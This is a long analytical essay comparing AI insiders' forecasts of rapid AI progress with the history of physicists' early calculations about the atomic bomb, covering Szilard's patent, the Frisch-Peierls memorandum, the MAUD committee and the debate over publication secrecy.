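# Early expert calculation and late public recognition: what past technologies teach about AI

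## The claim that experts see a technology's consequences first

People with technical knowledge have sometimes worked out what a technology would do years before politicians or the public paid attention. The standard example is the atomic bomb. By 1941 a committee of British scientists had concluded that a uranium bomb could work, but most of the world first heard of such a weapon in August 1945, after Hiroshima. Many people who build artificial intelligence now believe they are in a similar position to those scientists. They expect AI to transform the world within a few years, and they think hardly anyone outside their field has looked at the numbers.

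The best-known version of this claim came in June 2024 from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he wrote that only a few hundred people understood what was coming, and that most of them worked at the AI labs or lived around San Francisco. He thought it "strikingly plausible" that AI models would do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and he expected superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, by the end of the decade. He allowed that those few hundred people might prove an odd footnote, or they might go down in history like Leo Szilard, who conceived the nuclear chain reaction; Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory that built the atomic bomb; and Edward Teller, who worked there before championing the hydrogen bomb. The essay's closing chapter, *V. Parting Thoughts*, opens with another physicist, James Chadwick, remembering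 the spring of 1941, when he realised that the bomb was inevitable, had nobody to talk to about it and started taking sleeping pills.

Aschenbrenner also uses the bomb as a model of how everyone else will catch up. Szilard saw the danger early, but colleagues dismissed him. Most physicists changed their minds as experimental results came in, and the American government then launched the Manhattan Project, its wartime programme to build the bomb. Aschenbrenner expects AI to follow the same course, sped up by "genuinely terrifying demonstrations", such as an AI that helps a novice make a bioweapon. His other model is Covid. In late February 2020 he was buying masks and betting against the stock market while New York's mayor was encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved trillions of dollars in spending.

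Others have since made the same argument. The entrepreneur Matt Shumer compared February 2026 with February 2020 in a viral post, which SFist covered in *AI insiders are sounding alarms* (2026). *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?* (Posner, 2026) compared the engineers now raising alarms about AI to the Manhattan Project scientists.

These writers credit insiders with two different advantages. Aschenbrenner stated that he drew on public information, his own ideas and San Francisco gossip. On that account, insiders know few secrets but take published trends more seriously than other people do. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson praised Aschenbrenner's essay in a blog post also titled *Situational Awareness*, where one reader objected that tens of thousands of people must have drawn the same conclusions from the same public data. The other advantage is private information. The labs work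 with new models weeks before release, as Axios noted in *Behind the Curtain* (2026), and see early data on later ones months ahead, so their staff often warn about progress that nobody else can see. Outsiders can check arguments from public trends themselves, but to accept these warnings they have to trust the people making them.

### Four premises

The comparison with the atomic scientists works as a reason to heed AI insiders only if four separate things are true:

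1. Some experts did calculate the consequences of past technologies early.
2. People at the time could tell those experts from the ones who were wrong.
3. Outsiders could have acted usefully on what the experts told them.
4. AI is like those cases.

Szilard's record is good evidence that experts sometimes calculate a technology's consequences early. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, published a study of him by the researcher Katja Grace. MIRI's *New report* summarises her finding that Szilard correctly predicted that a chain reaction was possible and could produce a bomb thousands of times more powerful than any then in existence.

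It is less clear whether Szilard's foresight did any good. He secretly patented the chain reaction in 1934, but the patent neither kept the idea quiet nor got the military interested. In 1939 he and Albert Einstein alerted President Roosevelt. Posner follows the familiar account in crediting their letter with launching the Manhattan Project, but Grace found that the committee Roosevelt set up in response does not appear to have caused the American work to speed up later.

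It is hard to tell which experts are right because those who were wrong also had calculations. In a comment on Aaronson's post, Seth Finkelstein compared Aschenbrenner's essay with the old promise that nuclear power would make electricity too cheap to meter. Finkelstein wrote that the physics was sound but the practice was "an entirely different matter". Aaronson used the nuclear analogy to make the opposite point, that the novelist H. G. Wells and Szilard had sounded nutty about atomic weapons and were right. The history of nuclear physics therefore offers precedents for both believing and doubting expert predictions. People also remember warnings that came true more easily than those that failed, a distortion known as a selection effect.

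Self-interest also makes experts' claims harder to judge. Aschenbrenner went on to run a hedge fund of about $1.5 billion, according to Fortune (2025), and he profits if investors adopt his view. Matias (2026), in *Strange Stability*, concludes from a history of Cold War scientists that one should ask how insiders came by their knowledge and who benefits from their claims. Ball (2026), in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, goes further, saying the AI industry itself has imposed the extinction story. Self-interest doesn't make a forecast false, and someone who bets on a forecast presumably believes it, but an outsider can't tell from the forecaster's credentials whether it is right.

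The critics do not always dispute what the technology can do. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, agreed with Shumer that AI completes long, complex tasks at record speed, but called his other conclusions irresponsible. The security experts in Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (2026) thought recent AI incidents justified tighter oversight but not panic. Much of the disagreement is about AI's consequences, and knowing how to build a model is less helpful for judging those.

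Some critics, including people in the field, doubt the likeness between AI and the bomb. Interconnects, an AI researcher's newsletter, observed in *AI researchers' challenges* that some of the atomic analogies fail for direct technical reasons. *Against Aschenbrenner* makes the political objection that Aschenbrenner, by describing a national security race as inevitable, makes that race more likely. Unlike a calculation about uranium, a forecast about governments can change the behavior it predicts.

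### Derivation, extrapolation and judgement

An expert calculation is a quantitative estimate of what a technology will do or when it will arrive, made by people with technical knowledge. The term covers three different kinds of work.

A derivation follows from established laws and measured constants. In 1940, the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls used nuclear data to work out roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb would need. An extrapolation assumes that a measured trend will continue. One example is predicting that the computing power behind the largest AI models will triple next year because it has roughly tripled every year so far. An expert judgement is a probability or date without a full derivation or a measured trend behind it. In September 2026, Axios reported that the head of alignment science at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put the chance of AI killing humanity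 within a decade at over 10 percent.

Derivations, extrapolations and judgements deserve different degrees of trust because they fail in different ways. A derivation can be wrong because of a bad measurement or a process that everyone overlooked, but other specialists can repeat the work and remeasure the constants before anyone builds the device. An extrapolation can fail even if the arithmetic is correct, because no law of nature guarantees that the trend will continue. An outsider can check little about a judgement apart from the expert's reasoning, track record and motives.

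Even a good derivation usually shows that something is possible, but not when it will happen. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022) broke the making of the atomic bomb into steps and graded them by difficulty. Almost any major power could have completed the easy steps in under a year, while the extreme ones took many years of worldwide science or the largest industrial project ever undertaken. Ord counts political support among the prerequisites, and the time needed to win it can't be calculated from physics.

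### What the AI forecasts rest on

Many AI forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive work. Aschenbrenner's case for AGI by 2027 mixes extrapolation with judgement.

Aschenbrenner started from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The estimates he cited run from about 4 × 10²¹ operations for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 in 2023. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's summary of the International AI Safety Report, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Aschenbrenner put the long-run growth in training compute at half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of about 3.2. He added another half for better algorithms, which get the same result from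 less computing. Together these multiply "effective compute" by ten each year, or by 10,000 over four years. His headline figure for the four years after GPT-4 was a 100,000-fold increase, so he was counting on more than those two average rates. Part of the difference came from spending, as he thought it plausible that companies would spend over $100 billion on a computing cluster.

To get from computing power to ability he relies on scaling laws. A scaling law is a measured regularity that links a model's prediction error, for instance how badly it guesses the next word of a text, to the computing power, data and size used to train it. In its simplest form

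L = a · C⁻ᵇ

where L is the error, C is the training compute, and a and b are positive constants that researchers fit to experiments. Every tenfold increase in C then cuts the error by the same proportion. The formula looks like physics, but the constants come from fitting a curve to past models, so using it for much larger ones is extrapolation.

The next step in Aschenbrenner's argument relies on judgement, because guessing words better is still some way from doing a researcher's job. He compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler, and infers that another jump of that size could reach the level of a PhD or an expert, though he calls such comparisons "difficult and flawed". He also concedes that the labs might run out of text. Meta's Llama 3 had trained on over 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while a large archive of the web held about 30 trillion without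 duplicates. He replies that deep learning has overcome every supposed barrier so far. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach later judged that the essay's predictions for specific dates were more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions.

Since 2025 forecasters have also had a measure closer to real work, the time horizon. It is the length of task that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The research group METR times experts on software tasks, runs an AI on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the human time. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon does not indicate how long the AI can run unattended. METR adds that even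 an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs, because most work is messier than its tests.

One forecast combined extrapolation with judgement. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year. Two doublings would give 20 hours, so the trend implied somewhat under 20 by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounts raising that figure to 24 because recent progress might have been faster than the long-run trend. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, with a wide 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative.

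Statisticians have tested how reliable such trends are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that different treatments of the uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, but that a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) showed that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold steps. A straight line on the usual chart therefore need not mean that the difficulty of the tasks AI can do is rising steadily. METR warns that its standard tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November 2026, its researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*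 that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

Expert judgements can change faster than trends do. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 50 percent chance that AI would be able to replace a company's human researchers before 2029. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected this in 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). The new information was an estimate from METR that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate.

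### Five dates

"Scientists knew years before" can refer to when someone first had the idea, when someone produced the first sound number, when specialists came to agree, or when a government acted. Public recognition comes after these, when politicians, the press and ordinary people treat the consequence as real and important.

For the atomic bomb, these dates are far apart. Wells put atomic bombs into a novel, *The World Set Free*, in 1914 (Atomic Heritage Foundation, *Early Atomic Science*), but he had no calculation to support the idea. Frisch and Peierls made one in 1940. Their figure for the uranium was much too low, but they correctly concluded that a bomb was practicable. The British specialists agreed in the MAUD report of 1941, which urged "every effort" to produce such bombs. Government action is harder to date. Roosevelt was noncommittal when he first heard the case in October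 1939, but over breakfast the next morning he became convinced that atomic energy was worth exploring (Department of Energy, 2010). The full-scale American effort began in December 1941. The public learned of the bomb in August 1945.

Lead time is the number of years between a sound expert calculation and public recognition. For the atomic bomb it was about five years, and full-scale government action came less than two years after the calculation. Counting from Szilard's patent gives 11 years, and counting from Wells's novel gives 31. Only the count from the novel, a work of fiction, would support the claim that experts see decades ahead.

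Hiroshima closed the gap because it was a demonstration event, a visible event that convinces people whom the calculation had not. Aschenbrenner's bioweapon and hacking scenarios would be demonstration events for AI. The usefulness of an early calculation depends a good deal on whether such an event leaves time to act or is itself the disaster.

The premises and dates together suggest what to ask of any past case: what the experts calculated and from what inputs, how accurate they were, who disagreed at the time, when governments and the public recognized the consequences, and whether the early knowledge changed anything. The last question is the hardest to answer because a successful warning and a false alarm both end with no disaster. Telling them apart requires evidence about what would have happened without the warning.

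## The atomic bomb: what physicists calculated, 1933 to 1941

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, opened a discussion at a scientific meeting in Leicester. He told the audience that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". Nature covered the discussion under the heading *Atomic Transmutation*, and Today in Science History quotes the remark from the next day's Times.

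The physics blog Backreaction (2011) calls Rutherford's remark perfectly reasonable in context, though people often cite it as an expert's blunder. He was talking about a new accelerator that split atoms by firing protons at them. Running such a machine to gain energy makes about as much sense as manufacturing antimatter for fuel. According to Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1*, he also limited his judgement to the means and knowledge of the day, and Niels Bohr and Albert Einstein agreed with him. The press was less careful, and the Otago Daily Times, in *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), told readers in New Zealand that experiments had proved such hopes to be moonshine. Rutherford was right about accelerators, but as a general forecast about nuclear energy, his remark was proved wrong in less than six years.

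Leo Szilard, who had recently fled from the Nazis to London, recalled that the idea of a nuclear chain reaction came to him the same month, as he stepped off a kerb. If some element absorbed one neutron and gave off two, a large enough mass of it could sustain the reaction. Two neutrons would cause two reactions, those would cause four more, and after 80 doublings there would be about 10²⁴ reactions, roughly the number of atoms in a pound of uranium. He didn't know of any element that behaved this way.

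### What Szilard patented

Szilard filed a patent on the chain reaction in 1934. The historian Alex Wellerstein called it "a confused mess" on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog. Most of the patent describes a chain of alternating reactions in which carbon and beryllium nuclei absorb and release two kinds of neutral particle, the ordinary neutron and a double neutron. Nobody detected a double neutron until 2012. Each reaction would also have triggered only one more, so the process could not grow.

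Szilard suggested a growing chain reaction in which beryllium absorbs one neutron and releases two, but that reaction consumes energy. He then designed a simple power plant around whatever element might work. Wellerstein concluded that the patent described "definitely not a bomb, and not really a reactor", and that a reader in 1934 or 1935 could reasonably have dismissed it.

A reader called Gene, who had once tried to track down the official file on the patent, defended Szilard in the comments. He argued that the idea of double neutrons was hardly eccentric, since Rutherford had proposed them in 1920. According to the atomic masses published at the time, the beryllium reaction should have released energy, and the mistake was made by the physicists who had measured those masses. Szilard had named three candidate elements, including uranium, and had written that he could produce an explosion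 if the material was thicker than a critical value. Gene defended the vague language on the grounds that a sensible inventor drafts a patent as broadly as possible. Other physicists had not read the patent applications, so Gene thought they rejected Szilard because they believed atomic energy was impossible.

Wellerstein replied that Gene was picking the correct parts out of a great deal that was wrong. Szilard suspected uranium because it is radioactive, but radioactivity does not show that an element can sustain a chain reaction, and he did not know that uranium nuclei could split. Even if he had been right about the physics, the patent gave no reason to think that the reactions would be fast enough for an explosion.

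Szilard had a weapon in mind. In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Spencer Weart quotes his warning to the British government about "explosive bodies" thousands of times more powerful than ordinary bombs. Weart also notes that leading British physicists thought the scheme unworkable, and that they were right about the mechanisms Szilard was then considering. Szilard foresaw a bomb but could not do the calculations for one, because he did not know which material would work or how many neutrons each reaction would release.

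After years of testing elements, Szilard wrote to the Admiralty, which held the patent, and asked to withdraw it because he couldn't make the process work. His reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, date the letter to 21 December 1938. That same month in Berlin, the chemist Otto Hahn discovered that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them. On 26 January 1939, Szilard sent a telegram cancelling his request.

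### Fission and the two meanings of "conservative"

Fission, the splitting of a nucleus, releases about 20 million times as much energy as the explosion of a molecule of TNT. It was also the process Szilard had needed for a neutron chain reaction, and he and others saw at once that the fragments would have excess neutrons. By Ord's account, only Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had thought of such a reaction before 1939. Once the news of fission was out, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of the chain reaction independently within about a week, so Szilard's five years of foresight put him only days ahead of them.

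It was still unclear whether fission released enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. Each fission must on average cause at least one more, and some neutrons always escape or are absorbed by nuclei that do not split. Fermi, who had just moved to Columbia University in New York, reportedly made a rough calculation of the size of the hole that a kilogram of uranium would blow in Manhattan. He then concluded that such an explosion would never happen, because a splitting nucleus probably released too few neutrons.

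Szilard sent word to Fermi through Isidor Rabi, another Columbia physicist, that fission might lead to bombs and that physicists should keep their results secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Rabi and Szilard went to ask him why, and Fermi said there was only a remote possibility of a chain reaction. When Rabi pressed him, he put it at 10 percent, and Rabi replied that 10 percent was not remote if it meant they might die of it.

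Szilard later wrote that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, and Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would happen and taking precautions. Fermi had the usual scientific caution about announcing something untrue, while Szilard worried about being unprepared if a chain reaction proved possible. Rabi's point can be put as a rule that a precaution that would prevent a harm of size H and probability p is worth taking whenever its burden is less than p × H. At 10 percent, that holds for any harm more than ten times as large as the burden of the precaution. Szilard could therefore accept Fermi's number and still disagree with him about what to do. The rule assumes that the precaution works, and Fermi doubted this too, since he thought secrecy was pointless once other groups were publishing.

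The exchange is often cited in arguments about AI. Fermi said "Nuts!" a few weeks after the discovery of fission, when he was giving odds on one quantity that he was already preparing to measure. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, goes straight from the London street in 1933 to Fermi's reply, which makes it sound as if Fermi was dismissing Szilard's original idea.

Szilard borrowed $2,000 from a friend to rent a gram of radium, and on 3 March 1939 he and Walter Zinn detected neutrons from fission in one afternoon. Fermi's experiment detected them too. The Columbia physicists estimated about two neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), which made a chain reaction look barely possible. Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published similar findings that spring, after which any nuclear physicist could read that a chain reaction might work.

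The early enthusiasts also made mistakes. After further experiments that spring, Szilard and Fermi were inclined to believe that ordinary uranium mixed with water would sustain a chain reaction, until a visiting physicist, George Placzek, showed them why they were wrong.

### Why most physicists still doubted a bomb

Even with enough neutrons, a bomb looked remote in 1939. Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238, which absorbs many neutrons without splitting. The isotope that splits readily, uranium-235, makes up only 0.7 percent. The two are chemically identical, so separating them is extremely laborious. Bohr, who had worked out that uranium-235 was the important isotope, said that nobody could make a bomb without turning the United States into one huge factory.

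Bohr later joked that the Manhattan Project had proved him right. By Ord's figures, the project at its peak took about 0.4 percent of American GDP and 0.2 percent of the workforce. Bohr was right that the obstacle was industrial, but his estimate of its size, taken literally, was hundreds of times too high.

The first published estimate of a critical mass seemed to support the doubters. In May 1939 Francis Perrin, a colleague of Joliot-Curie's, calculated 44 tons, or 13 tons with a surrounding material that reflected escaping neutrons. Ord describes these as figures for uranium-235. That is probably a mistake, because Weart writes that physicists at the time pictured a bomb as tons of natural uranium and that nobody had seriously considered isolating much of the rare isotope. Weart says the French were entirely correct to expect no bomb of that kind for many years.

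*Predictions of critical radii for reactors and bombs 1939–45* (2025), which compares the wartime attempts at this calculation, finds that Perrin used a correct method and that Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist at Birmingham, did worse when he tried to improve on it. Peierls published a general formula in the autumn of 1939 but put no numbers into it, because physicists knew the constants only roughly.

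The advance came around February 1940, when Otto Frisch, who had helped to explain fission a year earlier and was now also in Birmingham, asked Peierls what would happen in a large sample of pure uranium-235 instead. They put rough values into Peierls's formula. According to *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020), the two men stared at each other after Frisch wrote down the answer, about 600 grams, and drew a bold frame around it.

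### How Frisch and Peierls got 600 grams

A critical mass exists because a lump of uranium produces neutrons throughout its volume but loses them through its surface. As a sphere grows, its volume increases faster than its surface, so above a certain radius it gains neutrons faster than it loses them. That critical radius depends on the mean free path, the distance a neutron typically travels before it hits a nucleus.

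Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, set out their inputs in a few lines, and anyone can repeat the arithmetic:

1. They took the density of uranium metal as 15 grams per cubic centimetre. Dividing by the mass of one atom gives n, about 3.8 × 10²² nuclei in each cubic centimetre.
2. They assumed a fission cross-section, σ, of 10⁻²³ square centimetres. The cross-section is the target area that each nucleus in effect presents to a neutron.
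3. The mean free path is L = 1/(nσ), which comes to 2.6 centimetres.
4. With 2.3 neutrons from each fission, Peierls's formula gave a critical radius of 0.8 L, or 2.1 centimetres.
5. A sphere of that radius has a volume of about 39 cubic centimetres and weighs roughly 600 grams.

*The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* (Reed, 2025) gives the modern value as about 46 kilograms, more than 75 times Frisch and Peierls's answer. Reed traces the underestimate to the cross-section. Frisch and Peierls had no measurement for fast neutrons hitting uranium-235. They argued from theory that almost every collision would cause fission, and used a value of 10⁻²³ square centimetres, or 10 barns. *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project & Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*, by the Los Alamos physicist Mark Chadwick (2021), gives today's best value as 1.2 barns.

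The radius is inversely proportional to the cross-section, and the mass depends on the cube of the radius, so an eightfold overestimate of the cross-section would by itself have made the mass several hundred times too small. But Frisch and Peierls also used too low a density and ignored neutrons that bounce off nuclei and so stay inside the metal for longer. Both simplifications increased the calculated mass.

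Historians of physics disagree about how excusable the 10-barn assumption was. *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* (2026) calls it physically wrong and about twenty times the value that physicists already had in 1940. *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass* (2024) argues that the choice was "not unreasonable at the time". Mark Chadwick thinks a Paris measurement of all collisions, including those that do not cause fission, may have misled Frisch and Peierls. But a well-known paper by Bohr had reported better evidence, a measurement of fission in natural uranium by the American physicist Merle Tuve, from which one could infer about 0.4 barns for uranium-235. Frisch and Peierls knew the paper but seem to have overlooked the measurement.

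### Why the conclusion survived

The claim that mattered to the British government was that a bomb was practicable, which required only a critical mass small enough for a country to produce. Forty-six kilograms is about 77 times the 600-gram estimate, but nearly a thousand times less than Perrin's 44 tons. In *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024), Reed calls the 600-gram estimate far too low but the analysis "fundamentally sound".

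In the non-technical part of their memorandum, Frisch and Peierls wrote that the only uncertainty was the critical size, which they had estimated from unconfirmed theory. They warned that the technical difficulties would increase if it was larger than they expected. They proposed separating a small amount of uranium-235 to settle the question, and suggested experiments to run in the meantime.

Frisch and Peierls were lucky as well as careful, because their error made the job look much easier than it was. They estimated that a plant with about 100,000 separating tubes could produce 100 grams of uranium-235 a day. At that rate, the 600 grams they thought a bomb needed would take six days, but the correct figure of 46 kilograms would take 15 months. They were also too optimistic about the separation process, which the Americans eventually used only for the first stage of the work. If they had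 calculated 46 kilograms in 1940, they might not have felt the same urgency.

Frisch and Peierls predicted the bomb's effects more accurately. Their estimate of the explosion, equal to 1,000 tons of dynamite, was too low, but they correctly expected it to destroy the centre of a big city. They predicted that wind would carry radioactive material for miles and thought the bomb could probably not be used without killing many civilians. They argued that no shelter would give effective protection on a large scale, so the best reply to a German bomb would be the threat of another one.

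### The committees' estimates against the outcomes

The memorandum led the British government to set up the MAUD committee. One member, James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron, knew Tuve's measurement and saw that the memorandum's figure of 10 barns was much too high. He also suspected that Tuve's figure was too low, because it was well under the nucleus's cross-sectional area of about 1.7 barns. The modern value lies between the two figures. Chadwick started a programme of measurements at Liverpool, with Frisch taking part, and by the summer of 1941 the committee estimated that the critical mass was most likely 9 kilograms and at worst 43.

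The MAUD Committee (1941) wrote that it had begun "with more skepticism than belief", but it concluded that a bomb with about 25 pounds (11 kilograms) of uranium-235 would do as much damage as 1,800 tons of TNT. It estimated that a plant to make three bombs a month would cost about £5 million, and it expected to have enough uranium-235 for one bomb by the end of 1943. The committee admitted that nobody could test the principle on a small scale, but thought its figure for the critical size was very unlikely to be wrong enough to change the conclusion.

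In November, a committee of the American National Academy of Sciences (1941) called the bomb "as sure as any untried prediction based upon theory and experiment can be". It could only estimate that a bomb would need between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235, because nobody had yet measured the cross-section well enough.

| Date | Estimate by | Critical mass |
|---|---|---|
| May 1939 | Perrin | 44 tons, or 13 with a reflector |
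| March 1940 | Frisch and Peierls | 0.6 kg |
| Summer 1941 | MAUD Committee | 9 kg most likely, 43 kg at worst |
| November 1941 | National Academy of Sciences | 2 to 100 kg |
| Modern value | Reed | about 46 kg |

The committees predicted the bomb's physics much more accurately than its cost. Ord compares the MAUD estimates with the Hiroshima bomb, which released as much energy as about 13,000 tons of TNT. He takes the British prediction as 3,600 tons, because MAUD's figure of 1,800 tons referred to damage, which makes the prediction too low by a factor of about four. But the actual bomb contained five or six times as much uranium-235 as the British had assumed, so their prediction of the energy per kilogram was close.

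The £5 million plant would have cost $20 million at the wartime exchange rate. The American plants for uranium-235 cost at least $870 million, more than 40 times as much, and Ord puts the running cost per bomb at about 70 times the British estimate. Some of the excess was deliberate, because the Americans built several kinds of separation plant at once in case one failed. The National Academy committee expected separation to cost up to $100 million, less than an eighth of the actual cost.

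The British predicted a date over a year and a half too early, although they assumed an immediate start and no major surprises. The Americans came closer, estimating that an all-out effort might deliver bombs in three or four years. The bombing of Hiroshima came three years and nine months later. The American forecast was partly a plan, because the government could spend more whenever the work fell behind.

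The physicists could calculate the bomb's energy and critical mass from constants they were measuring, but they had no comparable data for estimating the cost of a factory unlike any built before. In 1940 Frisch and Peierls acknowledged that they lacked the experience with large chemical plants needed to give a reliable figure, but they still wrote that the cost was "certainly not prohibitive".

### Who knew what, and when

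Hundreds of physicists had access to the papers that Frisch and Peierls used, but most did not do the calculation. According to Ord, the American programme went two years without considering a fast-neutron uranium-235 bomb, the only kind that would explode properly, until the British told the Americans about it. Soviet physicists worked it out for themselves.

The evidence about German calculations is confusing. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016) cites an anonymous 1942 report to the German army that put the critical mass at 10 to 100 kilograms. Historians tentatively credit this estimate to Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the German project. Yet when Heisenberg heard about Hiroshima, as a prisoner in England, he refused to believe it because he could not imagine the Americans having two tons of uranium-235. Hahn, a fellow prisoner, asked why he used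 to say that 50 kilograms would be enough. *Predictions of critical radii for reactors and bombs 1939–45* concludes that Heisenberg had apparently never done a bomb calculation. Before the end of August 1945, he gave his fellow prisoners a lecture that essentially reproduced the Los Alamos lecture. He had been capable of the calculation all along but had lacked a reason to think the answer would be worth having.

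Reputation would have been a poor guide for an outsider. In 1939 Bohr and Fermi both had Nobel Prizes, and both doubted that anyone would build a bomb. Anyone who funded Szilard in 1934 would have paid for a machine that could not work. Frisch and Peierls, who got the main conclusion right, were refugees whom Britain classed as enemy aliens. They were free to study uranium because the authorities considered it less sensitive than radar. Their memorandum led to the creation of a committee that they were not allowed to join, though it later took them on as consultants.

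Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls had given the MAUD Committee a short calculation that stated its inputs, so James Chadwick could check them against other people's measurements. In October 1941, Chadwick told two visiting American scientists that pure uranium-235, if anyone could produce it, had a 99 percent chance of exploding. Less than three years earlier, Fermi had put the chance of a chain reaction at 10 percent.

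## The atomic bomb: when governments and the public understood, 1939 to 1946

On 24 February 1939 Science Service, an American agency that supplied newspapers with science stories, reported that exploding uranium atoms might set one another off in a chain reaction. According to Weart, the agency's writer quoted Fermi as saying that the possibility was certainly present. Ord reports that the New York Times ran an article on the possibility of large fission explosions on 29 April. Newspaper readers could have heard about uranium explosions almost a year before Frisch and Peierls calculated that a bomb was feasible.

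H. G. Wells had written about atomic bombs even earlier, in a 1914 novel. He based them on the popular lectures of Frederick Soddy, a chemist who had studied radioactivity with Rutherford. In the novel, the bombs give whoever attacks first such an advantage that countries have to form a world government to control them. Szilard read the book in 1932 and later wrote that he kept his patent secret because he knew from Wells what a chain reaction would mean.

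In 1939, though, readers had no good way to judge the newspaper stories. Nobody had published a believable estimate of how much uranium a bomb would need, and Bohr thought the obstacles were enormous. Secrecy, which physicists were the first to propose, then kept the subject out of public view until Hiroshima.

### The dispute over publication

Szilard had wanted secrecy since 1935, when he suggested to the head of physics at Oxford that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries should show dangerous results only to each other. On 2 February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris that fission might make bombs possible, and that he would cable if the Americans decided to stop publishing. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie and mentioned his own work on fission, but not secrecy. When no cable came for weeks, the French group assumed Szilard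 had given up the idea, and they published their discovery that fission releases neutrons.

The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the journal Physical Review on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, argued for holding the papers back. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he accepted the majority's decision.

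At the end of March Szilard's group cabled Paris with a detailed plan. Physicists would still submit their papers to journals to establish who had discovered what, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists supported the plan, and Bohr went along with it despite doubting that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

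Joliot-Curie refused. Weart reconstructs his reasons from colleagues' recollections. He believed in open science and did not expect everyone to keep to a pact that, as far as he knew, came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. If others published first, he might lose the funding he needed to develop nuclear power, which he thought was much closer than a bomb. He had also learned that Science Service was already telling the American press about neutrons from uranium. On 7 April his group sent Nature an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which was too high and made a chain reaction look easier than it was.

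Joliot-Curie's paper appeared on 22 April and convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson, who later chaired the MAUD Committee, decided to warn his government. German physicists wrote to their education ministry and war office. In a study of Szilard published by MIRI in 2015, Katja Grace concluded that the paper caused several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. Joliot-Curie's silence probably would not have delayed them for long, since the Columbia group had similar results and any well-equipped laboratory could have repeated the experiment.

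Szilard had more success in 1940. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made graphite a suitable material for a nuclear reactor. When Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the senior physicist at Columbia, eventually persuaded him to keep it secret. German scientists measured carbon's absorption wrongly and relied instead on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to withhold a paper that described how to make the element now called plutonium. That summer Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, got journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them, and within weeks he had stopped American publication of sensitive results without government help.

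Grace judged that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, although this may have made little difference because the Germans were far behind for other reasons. The carbon case is weaker than it looks because, as Ord points out, Soviet physicists published an accurate measurement in Physical Review in 1940, and the Germans don't seem to have noticed it.

The historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that the censorship campaign was Szilard's most important contribution. The campaign got physicists used to having their papers reviewed for security, and the government gradually took over the system. In 1945 the secrecy helped the army keep Szilard's own objections from the President. Most of those involved expected it to end soon after the war, but it became permanent.

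### Einstein's letter and the Uranium Committee

The American government had heard about fission before Einstein wrote to Roosevelt. In March 1939 Pegram telephoned the Navy and arranged for Fermi to meet its representatives, who expressed interest and asked to be kept informed. The physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth records no other result in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official history that the government released in August 1945.

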